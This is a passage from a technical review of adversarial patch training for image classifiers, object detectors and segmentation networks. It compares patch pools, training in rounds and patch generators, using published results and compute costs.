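REIN-EAD replaces the noise with a pool of optimized patches. Before training, Yang and colleagues run PGD against the backbone alone, using single images and no camera movement. For face recognition, they processed about 50,000 training images in 20 minutes on eight RTX 3090 GPUs. The whole pool took 2.7 GPU-hours, less than Incremental Patch Generation (IPG) needed for one patch. But these patches are much easier to make, because each apparently only has to work on one small picture of a face, while IPG patches have to work on all kinds of photographs.

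The pool also goes out of date more slowly than usual, because the backbone's weights stay frozen in the face and object classifiers while the other parts learn. A patch that corrupts the backbone's features before training therefore still corrupts them in the last epoch, and the rest of the model has to learn to work with the corrupted features. In the *IPG* test, training could change the detector's features until the old patches stopped working. But an attacker can still target the parts of REIN-EAD that did change.

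Training REIN-EAD took 188 GPU-hours, about 1.4% of which went to making the pool of patches. Remaking the pool for each of the 90 epochs would have added about 240 GPU-hours, more than doubling the total. DOA, the patch training method of Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, runs ten new attack steps for each batch and took 376 GPU-hours. Reusing the pool explains only part of the difference, because DOA also retrains the backbone.

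The saving over random noise is less clear. Yang and colleagues write that REIN-EAD trains faster than EAD. Their table lists 175 GPU-hours for EAD, and the REIN-EAD run they describe, with four GPUs for 2.5 hours and eight for about 12, adds up to about 107. The two systems also differ in how many views they use and how they train the policy, so these totals don't isolate the saving from the pool.

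### Unseen and adaptive attacks

The face recognition tests used patches that covered 8% of the image. An impersonation attack makes the system mistake one person for another, and a dodging attack keeps it from recognizing the person. The table shows the worst result from several adaptive attacks.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Impersonation success | Dodging success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
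| DOA | 79.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| EAD, random patches | 90.5% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| REIN-EAD, patch pool | 89.0% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

REIN-EAD also resisted four attack methods that had not contributed to its pool. They succeeded in 1–7% of impersonation attempts and 1–14% of dodging attempts. Each test used 100 pairs of faces, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two pairs. REIN-EAD was less effective against larger patches. The strongest of the four attacks was 3DAdv, which optimizes a patch to work from many angles. It succeeded in 34% of dodging attempts when the patch covered 12% of the image.

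Yang and colleagues also tested REIN-EAD on scanned 3D objects, where ordinary attacks succeeded 2–4% of the time. An adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time, versus 60% against DOA and 100% against the undefended classifier. In a driving simulator, the detector's average precision stayed at 82–83% under four attacks, compared with 28–39% without the defense.

The most direct adaptive attack would compute gradients through every view and every camera movement, which takes nearly 90 GB of memory for only four views. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them made the attack possible on EAD with four views, but not on REIN-EAD with 16. REIN-EAD was instead tested against substitute attacks. One optimized a patch to work on average over random camera movements, another tried to corrupt the perception model's memory of earlier views, and a third tried to make the camera stay still.

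Leaving out the attack through the whole system may not have changed the results much. On EAD, that attack succeeded in 7.3% of impersonation attempts, compared with 8.3% for the attack that averaged over random movements. But the researchers suspect that the long chain of calculations made the gradients too small or too large to be useful. If so, stronger patches could exist that the optimizer failed to find. An attack that didn't rely on those gradients would help check this.

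### Pool or extra views?

Yang and colleagues added the parts of their face recognition system one at a time, which helps separate the effect of the pool from that of the camera. The table shows impersonation success rates. Its adaptive attack on REIN-EAD is the version that averages over random camera movements.

| Version | 3DAdv | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Several random views, ordinary classifier | 76.8% | 76.8% |
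| Random views, trained perception model | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Chosen views (EAD without patches) | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| REIN-EAD without a pool | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| REIN-EAD with a one-step FGSM pool | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| REIN-EAD with a PGD pool | 7.4% | 4.2% |

Most of the robustness comes from the extra views and from learning how to use them. Together they lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 98.0% to 6.4%, and the pool lowered it by only another 2.2 points. 3DAdv makes patches that survive a change of angle, so looking from several random angles was not enough. The model had to learn which views to look for and how to combine them.

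The pool helped more against 3DAdv, cutting its success rate from 12.8% to 7.4%. Results varied by only about one point across five runs, so the improvement is probably not due to chance. A pool of weaker patches, made with a single FGSM step, gave no benefit. There is little reason to reduce the number of attack steps, since making the whole PGD pool took only 20 minutes.

The most useful missing experiment is to train a model with a fixed camera on the same pool of patches and then attack it with new ones. The results from *IPG* and nuScenes suggest that it would be much less robust than REIN-EAD. Software that checks uploaded photographs, for example, gets only one view of each scene, so it could use the pool but not the camera movement that gave REIN-EAD most of its robustness.

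## Refreshing the patches in rounds

To keep a patch pool from going out of date, developers can remake it several times during training. Training in rounds is a compromise between keeping the same pool throughout and making new patches for every batch:

1. Train the model for a while.
2. Hold its weights fixed and optimize a new set of patches against them.
3. Train the model on the new patches, either alone or together with the old ones.
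4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

### What a round costs

If each round needs $N$ new patches that take $c$ hours apiece, followed by $t$ hours of training, then $R$ rounds take

$$R\,(Nc+t)$$

hours. To compare this with patch training at every update, suppose that each patch takes $S$ attack steps, the model gets $U$ updates per round, and an attack step processes $b$ times as many images as a model update. Relative to ordinary training with the same number of updates, the compute is

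$$\frac{R\,(bNS+U)(F+B)}{R\,U\,(F+B)}=1+\frac{bNS}{U}.$$

Patch training at every update takes $K+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training. Refreshing the patches in rounds replaces $K$ in that factor with $bNS/U$, so a very long attack can fit the compute budget if the model trains on the resulting patches for long enough.

For example, one of Metzen and colleagues' test attacks on Tiny ImageNet takes 2,500 steps on half-size batches, and an epoch has about 781 updates. Making one patch per epoch with this attack would add 0.5 × 2,500 / 781 = 1.6 times the compute of ordinary training. The 11-hour run would take about 29 hours, instead of the roughly 570 days needed to run the attack before every update. The patches in a round don't depend on each other, so a developer with several processors can optimize them at the same time.

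The patches stay the same throughout a round, so the model can easily overfit to them, as Metzen and colleagues warn.

### Early versions that replaced the old perturbations

Researchers first tried training in rounds on universal perturbations. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) generated ten perturbations against VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier. They then fine-tuned the network for five epochs, adding a randomly chosen perturbation to each training image with 50% probability.

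Before fine-tuning, a new perturbation changed the network's prediction on 93.7% of validation images. After fine-tuning, a new one did so on 76.2%. The figure rose to 80.0% after a second round, which used ten more perturbations made against the fine-tuned network and another five epochs of training. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

One likely reason is that a network has far more than ten universal weaknesses, so removing ten leaves many others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five perturbations for another network, GoogLeNet, the patterns had little in common pixel by pixel. They also collected the directions in which individual images were easiest to misclassify, many of which lay close to a small subspace. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled a third network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random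 noise.

The training perturbations may also have been too weak, since the test used perturbations at full strength. During fine-tuning, the researchers scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network on the image it was added to, because this led to less overfitting than using a fixed strength.

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) replaced the small pool with a network trained to produce many universal perturbations against a fixed classifier. This removes the limit on the number of perturbations per round, but the network still learns the weaknesses of one saved set of weights, so its perturbations also go out of date as the classifier trains.

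### Keeping every old perturbation

A model trained only on the newest perturbations can forget how to resist earlier ones, so an attacker can return to something like them. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to prevent this with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far.

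In the pure form of this method, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average against all past classifiers, and the defender trains a new classifier on all past perturbations. The final defense picks one of the saved classifiers at random. Storing dozens of networks takes too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues trained a single network to approximate the whole collection and attacked only that network. The old perturbations take almost no storage, since each is a single image.

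Let $\ell_0$ be the average loss on clean images and $\ell_j$ the average loss with perturbation $j$ added. In round $n$, the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\ell_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}\ell_j\right].$$

Older perturbations get more weight, because more of the past classifiers would have trained on them. In round 10, clean images get 36% of the weight, the first perturbation gets 18%, and the ninth, which is the newest, gets 0.9%. This weighting protects against forgetting but makes the network slow to adapt to a new attack.

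Each round had 5,000 or 10,000 model updates and twice as many attack steps. An attack step used 100 images and a model update used 256, so by the cost formula the whole procedure takes

$$1+2\times\frac{100}{256}\approx1.8$$

times the compute of ordinary training. Running a 10,000-step attack before every update would take about 3,900 times as much. The learning-rate schedules imply at least 45 rounds in the longest-round experiments and 80 in the others.

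After each round, Pérolat and colleagues optimized a new perturbation against the current network and measured the network's accuracy against it before using it in training. Any robustness in this test must come from training on earlier perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, fictitious play gave much better accuracy under attack than ordinary training or training on image-specific noise, which gave no protection at this strength. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 8 levels, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images.

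They also trained on circular patches at random positions, with a diameter of 40% of the image on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet. Fictitious play was more robust to new patches than ordinary training on both datasets, but had slightly lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. In the patch experiments, they compared it only with ordinary training because they knew of no earlier defense designed for patches.

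These results suggest that robustness can build up over many rounds if the old perturbations stay in the training set. But each test used a single attack with one group of settings, and Metzen and colleagues later found that such attacks can miss serious weaknesses.

### Six generations of patches on YOLOv10

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* compares keeping old patches with replacing them. Bayer, Becker and colleagues, who also ran the eigenpatch experiments, started with an ordinary YOLOv10 detector and optimized first-generation patches to hide people from it. They then trained a first-generation detector on those patches, optimized second-generation patches against that detector, and so on. They report results for patches up to the sixth generation.

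The researchers ran four versions of the procedure, with one or three training patches generated per round and the old patches either dropped or kept. By the fifth round, the detector trained on between one and 15 patches, depending on the version.

For testing, they optimized four more patches per generation against the same detector as the training patches, with the same settings. They resized each patch to half the shorter side of the person's bounding box and pasted it onto people in the evaluation images. The detectors were trained on COCO, while the patches seem to have been optimized on the Inria pedestrian photographs.

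Every detector faced every generation of test patches. The score for each pairing is

$$\Delta AP=AP_{\text{grey}}-AP_{\text{patch}},$$

the drop in average precision compared with plain grey patches of the same size. This leaves out the small loss that comes from covering part of a person. A lower value means a more robust detector.

| Patches per round | Old patches | Hardened detectors | Later patches on other detectors |
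|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dropped | similarly poor against every generation | slightly weaker |
| 3 | dropped | better against their own generation, worse again one round later | much weaker |
| 1 | kept | also better against earlier generations | stronger, with ups and downs |
| 3 | kept | the same pattern, with better scores overall | stronger, with ups and downs |

With one patch per round and no old patches, $\Delta AP$ averaged 0.10 across the pairings and reached 0.16 at worst. All the hardened detectors resisted first-generation patches better than the ordinary detector did. Otherwise, the generations of the detector and the patch made little difference.

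Three patches per round helped, but the benefit didn't last. For example, the detector trained on second-generation patches resisted other second-generation patches better than the third-generation detector did. Bayer and colleagues conclude that three patches were not diverse enough. Keeping all the old patches largely solved this problem.

The next generation of patches still worked. No version restored the detector's performance to its level with grey patches, and the paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against this kind of attack. That conclusion is fair for up to 15 patches, but the results are weaker evidence about patch training in general, since Metzen and colleagues used a thousand stored patches for their Tiny ImageNet classifier, and Pérolat and colleagues appear to have run many more rounds.

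### Stronger patches for other detectors

The later patches also worked on detectors that were not used to make them. Bayer and colleagues tested every generation of patches on 21 ordinary detectors from the YOLOv9, v10, v11 and v12 families. When the training kept old patches, later generations tended to lower average precision further, though not steadily.

This makes sense if the easiest attacks no longer work on a hardened detector. The attacker then has to find patterns that exploit a more basic weakness, which other detectors may share. Developers could use such patches in a pool for a different model, although nobody in this study tried it.

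The abstract states more generally that higher-order patches transfer better than lower-order ones. When the training dropped old patches, second-generation patches did transfer better than first-generation ones, but the overall trend was for higher-order patches to transfer worse, especially with three patches per round. Bayer and colleagues suggest that detectors from early rounds still process images much like ordinary ones, so patches made against them transfer more easily. All 21 test detectors belong to the YOLO family, so the results may not carry over to very different designs.

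The transfer test could also help explain why detectors trained on three patches per round did better than those trained on one when both kept old patches. Either the detectors were more robust or the patches made against them were weaker. The paper reports that the 21 detectors had lower average precision under the third-, fourth- and sixth-generation patches from the three-patch version. That would mean the patches were stronger, but the paper takes it as evidence that they were weaker. One of these statements must be a mistake, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

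### Does robustness accumulate?

The most informative numbers are the scores of each detector against the next generation of patches, because those patches target that exact detector. If $D_n$ is the detector after round $n$ and $P_{n+1}$ is the set of test patches optimized against it, robustness accumulates when

$$\Delta AP(D_0,P_1),\quad \Delta AP(D_1,P_2),\quad \Delta AP(D_2,P_3),\ \dots$$

gets smaller. Scores against older patches only show whether the detector remembers what it learned.

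Bayer and colleagues find that later detectors tend to have higher average precision in all four versions, but each score is an average over all generations of patches. A detector could improve its score by resisting five old generations while remaining just as vulnerable to the next one. The average also includes patches tailored to later detectors rather than to the one being tested.

When each round uses one new patch and no old ones, there is little sign that protection accumulates across rounds. The results suggest that a round may not even protect the detector against the generation of patches it trained on. The test patches came from the same attack on the same detector as the training patch, yet training on one did not clearly protect against the others. With three patches per round, the protection extended to other patches of that generation but weakened after another round, much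 as repeated fine-tuning failed to help VGG-F.

Keeping old patches clearly helps the detector keep resisting them, but it is less certain whether it also makes the next attack harder. Later patches transfer better, which suggests that the attacker had to find more general patterns, but a more general patch may be just as damaging to the detector it was made for. Keeping old patches also gives the detector more patches to learn from, so part of the improvement may come from the larger number rather than the mix of generations.

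Six generations are too few to show whether the process would eventually settle, and Bayer and colleagues leave that question open. Each patch took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090, so the three training patches per round took 10.5 hours, and the four test patches took another 14. Making one patch before every update would instead take about 270 days per epoch on COCO with batches of 64 images.

A stronger attacker might also do more damage than these scores indicate, because the test patches were optimized with the same settings as the training patches. Bayer and colleagues note that a different learning rate, optimizer or number of epochs could produce stronger patches. They also attacked only person detection, although the original detector had learned all 80 COCO classes.

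Neither the YOLOv10 experiments nor Pérolat and colleagues' patch experiments compared training in rounds with making new patches at every update, on the same detector and with the same total compute. That comparison would show whether the attack steps are better used in long attacks, which produce a few strong patches that gradually go out of date, or in short attacks, which produce many weaker patches that fit the model's current weights.

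## A second network that produces the patches

A long attack takes thousands of steps to make one patch and keeps only the finished pixels, so it has to start over for the next patch. A generator, like the network that Hayes and Danezis trained to make universal perturbations, stores what it learns in its weights and makes each new patch in one forward pass. The model keeps changing during patch training, so developers have to keep updating the generator too.

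The setup comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make realistic images while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In patch training, the model that needs protecting replaces the discriminator. After training, developers keep that model and discard the generator.

### Where the compute goes

In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) were the first to train a classifier on adversarial patches produced by a second network. Optimizing one universal patch took several minutes, while their generator produced one in less than a second.

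That comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the generator. Each generator update needs a full forward and backward pass through the classifier, just like an attack step. The trainer generates a batch of patches, pastes them into images and runs the classifier forward and backward to get the pixel gradients. It then continues the backward pass through the generator and updates the generator's weights instead of the pixels. The generator itself adds little compute, since a rough count from its layer sizes gives about 0.4 billion multiplications per patch, compared with about 20 billion per image for VGG-19, the largest of the VGG classifiers.

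The generator saves compute because each update improves all the patches it can make, much as meta adversarial training improves its stored patches a little at a time. The generator has about 13 million weights, roughly the number of values in a thousand 64×64 color patches, but it may not produce a thousand different patches.

### Training the classifier and the generator together

The generator $G$ receives a vector of random numbers $z$ and a target class $c$, and outputs a 64×64 patch. The trainer cuts the patch into a circle, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image, rotates it by up to 45 degrees and places it at random. With $\phi$ for the generator's weights, and $r$ now covering size and angle as well as position, the generator minimizes

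$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,A(x,G_\phi(z,c),r),c\big)\Big],$$

which makes the classifier more likely to predict the target class. The classifier minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,A(x,G_\phi(z,c),r),y\big)+L(\theta,x,y)+2L(\theta,w,c)\Big],$$

where $w$ is a clean image that really belongs to class $c$. The first two terms reward correct answers on patched and clean images. The last one blocks an easy way out: a classifier could defeat every patch aimed at "toaster" by never predicting "toaster" again.

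Gittings and colleagues started from classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. They first trained the generator alone for 500 epochs, until about 80% of its patches succeeded, and then alternated between training the generator and the classifier for every batch. The classifier's learning rate was 5,000 times lower than the generator's, which should help the generator keep up.

If all the image sets are the same size, one round of updates takes

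$$(F+B)+3(F+B)=4(F+B),$$

plus the small amount for the generator. Only the first $F+B$ belongs to the attack. The rest pays for the three terms of the classifier's loss.

The whole procedure took two to three hours on one GTX 1080 Ti. At five minutes per patch, ordinary optimization would have produced about 36 patches in three hours. The paper shows patches from as late as epoch 2,500, which leaves about four seconds per epoch, too little for a full pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million images. An epoch probably means a few batches, so this was a short fine-tuning run.

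### Classifiers under new patches

Gittings and colleagues optimized the test patches separately rather than taking them from the generator, with 1,000 steps and five restarts, using two methods. The first, Brown and colleagues' attack, adjusts the patch's pixels directly. The second uses a deep image prior, in which the attacker adjusts the weights of a small network that produces the patch, giving it smoother, more natural textures.

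The table shows accuracy under the direct pixel attack. "Old patches" were optimized against the original classifier, and "new patches" against the finished one.

| Classifier | Patch size | Undefended | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| | 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 10% | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| | 25% | 1.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
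| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| | 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

Accuracy on clean images did not fall for any of the three, and for VGG-19 it rose from 69.2% to 72.5%. The deep image prior gave similar results. A few hours of fine-tuning gave the networks a good deal of robustness against new patches that cover a tenth of the image, but much less against patches that cover a quarter.

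Gittings and colleagues also report how often the classifier predicted the attacker's target class. For VGG-19 and new 10% patches, this rate fell from 91.0% to 5.3%. But accuracy was 41.0%, so more than half of the images received some other wrong label. These errors were a side effect, since the attacker had optimized the patches for the target class. A patch optimized to cause any wrong label would probably reduce accuracy further, but the paper doesn't test one.

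The test patches also targeted the same ten classes the generator trained on, so a patch targeting a different class might work better.

In a physical test, the researchers printed a patch aimed at "potpie" and photographed it 126 times near various objects. The undefended VGG-19 predicted "potpie" in 84 photographs and the right object in 9. After training, the counts were 5 and 71. The researchers apparently made this patch against the undefended network, so the result only tests the defense against old patches.

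The experiments don't include a classifier trained with ordinary attack steps for the same number of hours, so they can't show whether using the generator reduces robustness, or by how much.

### Detectors did much worse

In 2021, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse extended the method to object detectors in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. They fine-tuned Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN models already trained on COCO. The generator made patches for all 80 COCO classes, each meant to make the detector report an object that wasn't there. The detector's loss had one term for clean images and one for patched images.

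The paper gives no training time. It lists 270,000 "epochs" for training the generator alone and another 270,000 for training both networks, but these must be batches. With 16 images per batch, a common choice for these detectors, each stage would be about 37 epochs of COCO. At one pass per batch in the first stage and three in the second, the total is roughly 150 epochs' worth of passes. This is about three times the 48 epochs listed for PBCAT, which is a lot for a method meant to save compute.

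The table shows mAP over ten classes for patches covering 5% to 25% of the image. Gittings and colleagues optimized all of them separately from the generator, but don't report the number of steps or restarts.

| Detector and backbone | Pixel attack: undefended | Old patches | New patches | Image prior: undefended | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
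| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.5 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 19.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.5 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 28.3 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.4 | 40.6 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

The defense protected the first Faster R-CNN well against old pixel patches but barely against new ones. The detector scored 33.1 with the old patches, close to its 36.4 with random-noise patches covering the same area, but only 5.6 with the new patches. About 94% of the apparent gain vanished, almost the same share as with the fixed pool in the *IPG* experiment, even though this generator kept changing throughout training. Only Mask R-CNN with the larger backbone kept a gain of around ten points under both attacks.

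The paper reports all this and concludes that most of the detectors are not well defended against new patches. Gittings and colleagues' poster on the work charts only the results for the old patches and refers readers to the paper for the rest. Someone who saw only the poster would get a very different impression.

### A generator with a narrow repertoire

The old patches made with the image prior cut the first Faster R-CNN's score to 9.7, while the old pixel patches cut it only to 33.1. The image-prior patches were no better adapted to the finished detector, so Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator couldn't produce anything similar enough to them. They also think it made too few kinds of attack to prepare the detectors for new patches, though they list training time, the optimizer and the schedule as other possible causes.

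The main danger of training against a generator is mode collapse, where the generator ignores its random input and outputs the same pattern for a class every time. This can happen if one pattern per class fools the model, because the generator's loss rewards patches that work but doesn't reward variety. The model then learns to resist those patterns, the generator's success rate falls, and the training curves look the same as they would for a model that is robust to patches in general.

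In both studies, variety came from the random input, the target class and the random placement. Varying the target class seems to matter somewhat. Gittings and colleagues trained classifiers against generators that covered between 1 and 50 classes, and the number of classes hardly affected accuracy under attack. But on the two Inception networks, large pixel patches were more likely to make the network predict the target class when the generator had covered very few classes.

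Researchers working on image-wide noise have tried to enforce variety directly. Mopuri and colleagues (2018) trained a generator of universal perturbations with a diversity objective as well as one for fooling the classifier. Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, built a generator that repeatedly refines its noise with random inputs, and found that classifiers trained with it were more robust on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a method of this kind with an extra diversity loss. No one appears to have added a diversity loss to patch training.

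### A larger generator for street scenes

The more recent *SegGuard* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024) reports the strongest results for a patch generator. It applies the method to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using Cityscapes, which has 2,975 finely labeled training images and 19 classes. The generator trained alone for 20 epochs and then with the network for 50. Because the network has two loss terms, this takes about as many passes as 170 ordinary epochs, on a small dataset. Optimizing a single patch took over an hour.

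The experiments compared small generators, which make 64×64 patches, with large ones, which make 256×512 patches. Some generators received a target class and were trained to make the network predict that class across the whole image. Others had no target and were trained only to cause errors.

The test measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the IoU for the class each patch was meant to insert, averaged over the 19 classes. The first column of results is for patches from a generator that was apparently trained from scratch against the finished network. The other columns are for patches optimized pixel by pixel against the finished network, with an unreported number of steps and restarts.

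| Generator used in training | DDRNet, generated patches | DDRNet, optimized patches | BiSeNet, optimized patches | ICNet, optimized patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Small, no target | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Large, no target | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Small, with target class | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Large, with target class | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

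The DDRNet trained against the small generator with target classes shows why generated patches are a poor test. It scored 0.76 against them, the best in its column, but only 0.27 against optimized patches. With the large generator, the gap nearly disappeared, and clean performance fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

The large generator may have helped because its patches were more varied, or because they had far more detail, much closer to that of the 300×600 test patches. In a *SegGuard* supplementary experiment with a seven-layer generator, using 16 times as many channels per layer raised the score only from 0.68 to 0.75. This suggests that patch size matters more than the number of weights.

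The 0.74 also needs to be tested with stronger attacks. New patches did no more damage to this network than old ones did (0.75), which could mean that the network is robust or that the attack got stuck. Without a target class, a generator lowered the undefended DDRNet's mean IoU to 0.36, while the pixel attack lowered it only to 0.53. Both attacks left the hardened network's mean IoU at 0.74 or 0.75, which is encouraging. However, Metzen and colleagues had to vary the step size and starting image before some of their attacks worked.

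The researchers also trained a generator to make a chosen class disappear, but its patches had the same effect whichever class they specified. The loss did not penalize attacking every class at once. The researchers did not train a defense against these patches.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, have replaced GANs for much image generation, and attackers use them to make patches. *BadPatch* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion to turn an ordinary picture into a patch that attacks person detectors. *AdvDenoise* (Li, Wang and Li, 2024) adds noise to a finished patch and removes it again to get related patches, and reports making 100 patches in 48% less time than earlier methods. As a defense, *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to redraw the image before detection and does not change the detector's training.

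No published study appears to have trained a model against patches from a diffusion model, so there are no adaptive attacks on such a model to report. One obstacle is that a diffusion model needs many passes to make one patch, so it loses the main advantage of a generator if every batch needs new patches. It would be better suited to supplying a pool of patches that developers refresh in rounds. Patches from *AdvDenoise* might be too similar for such a pool, because the method searches close to a patch that already works.
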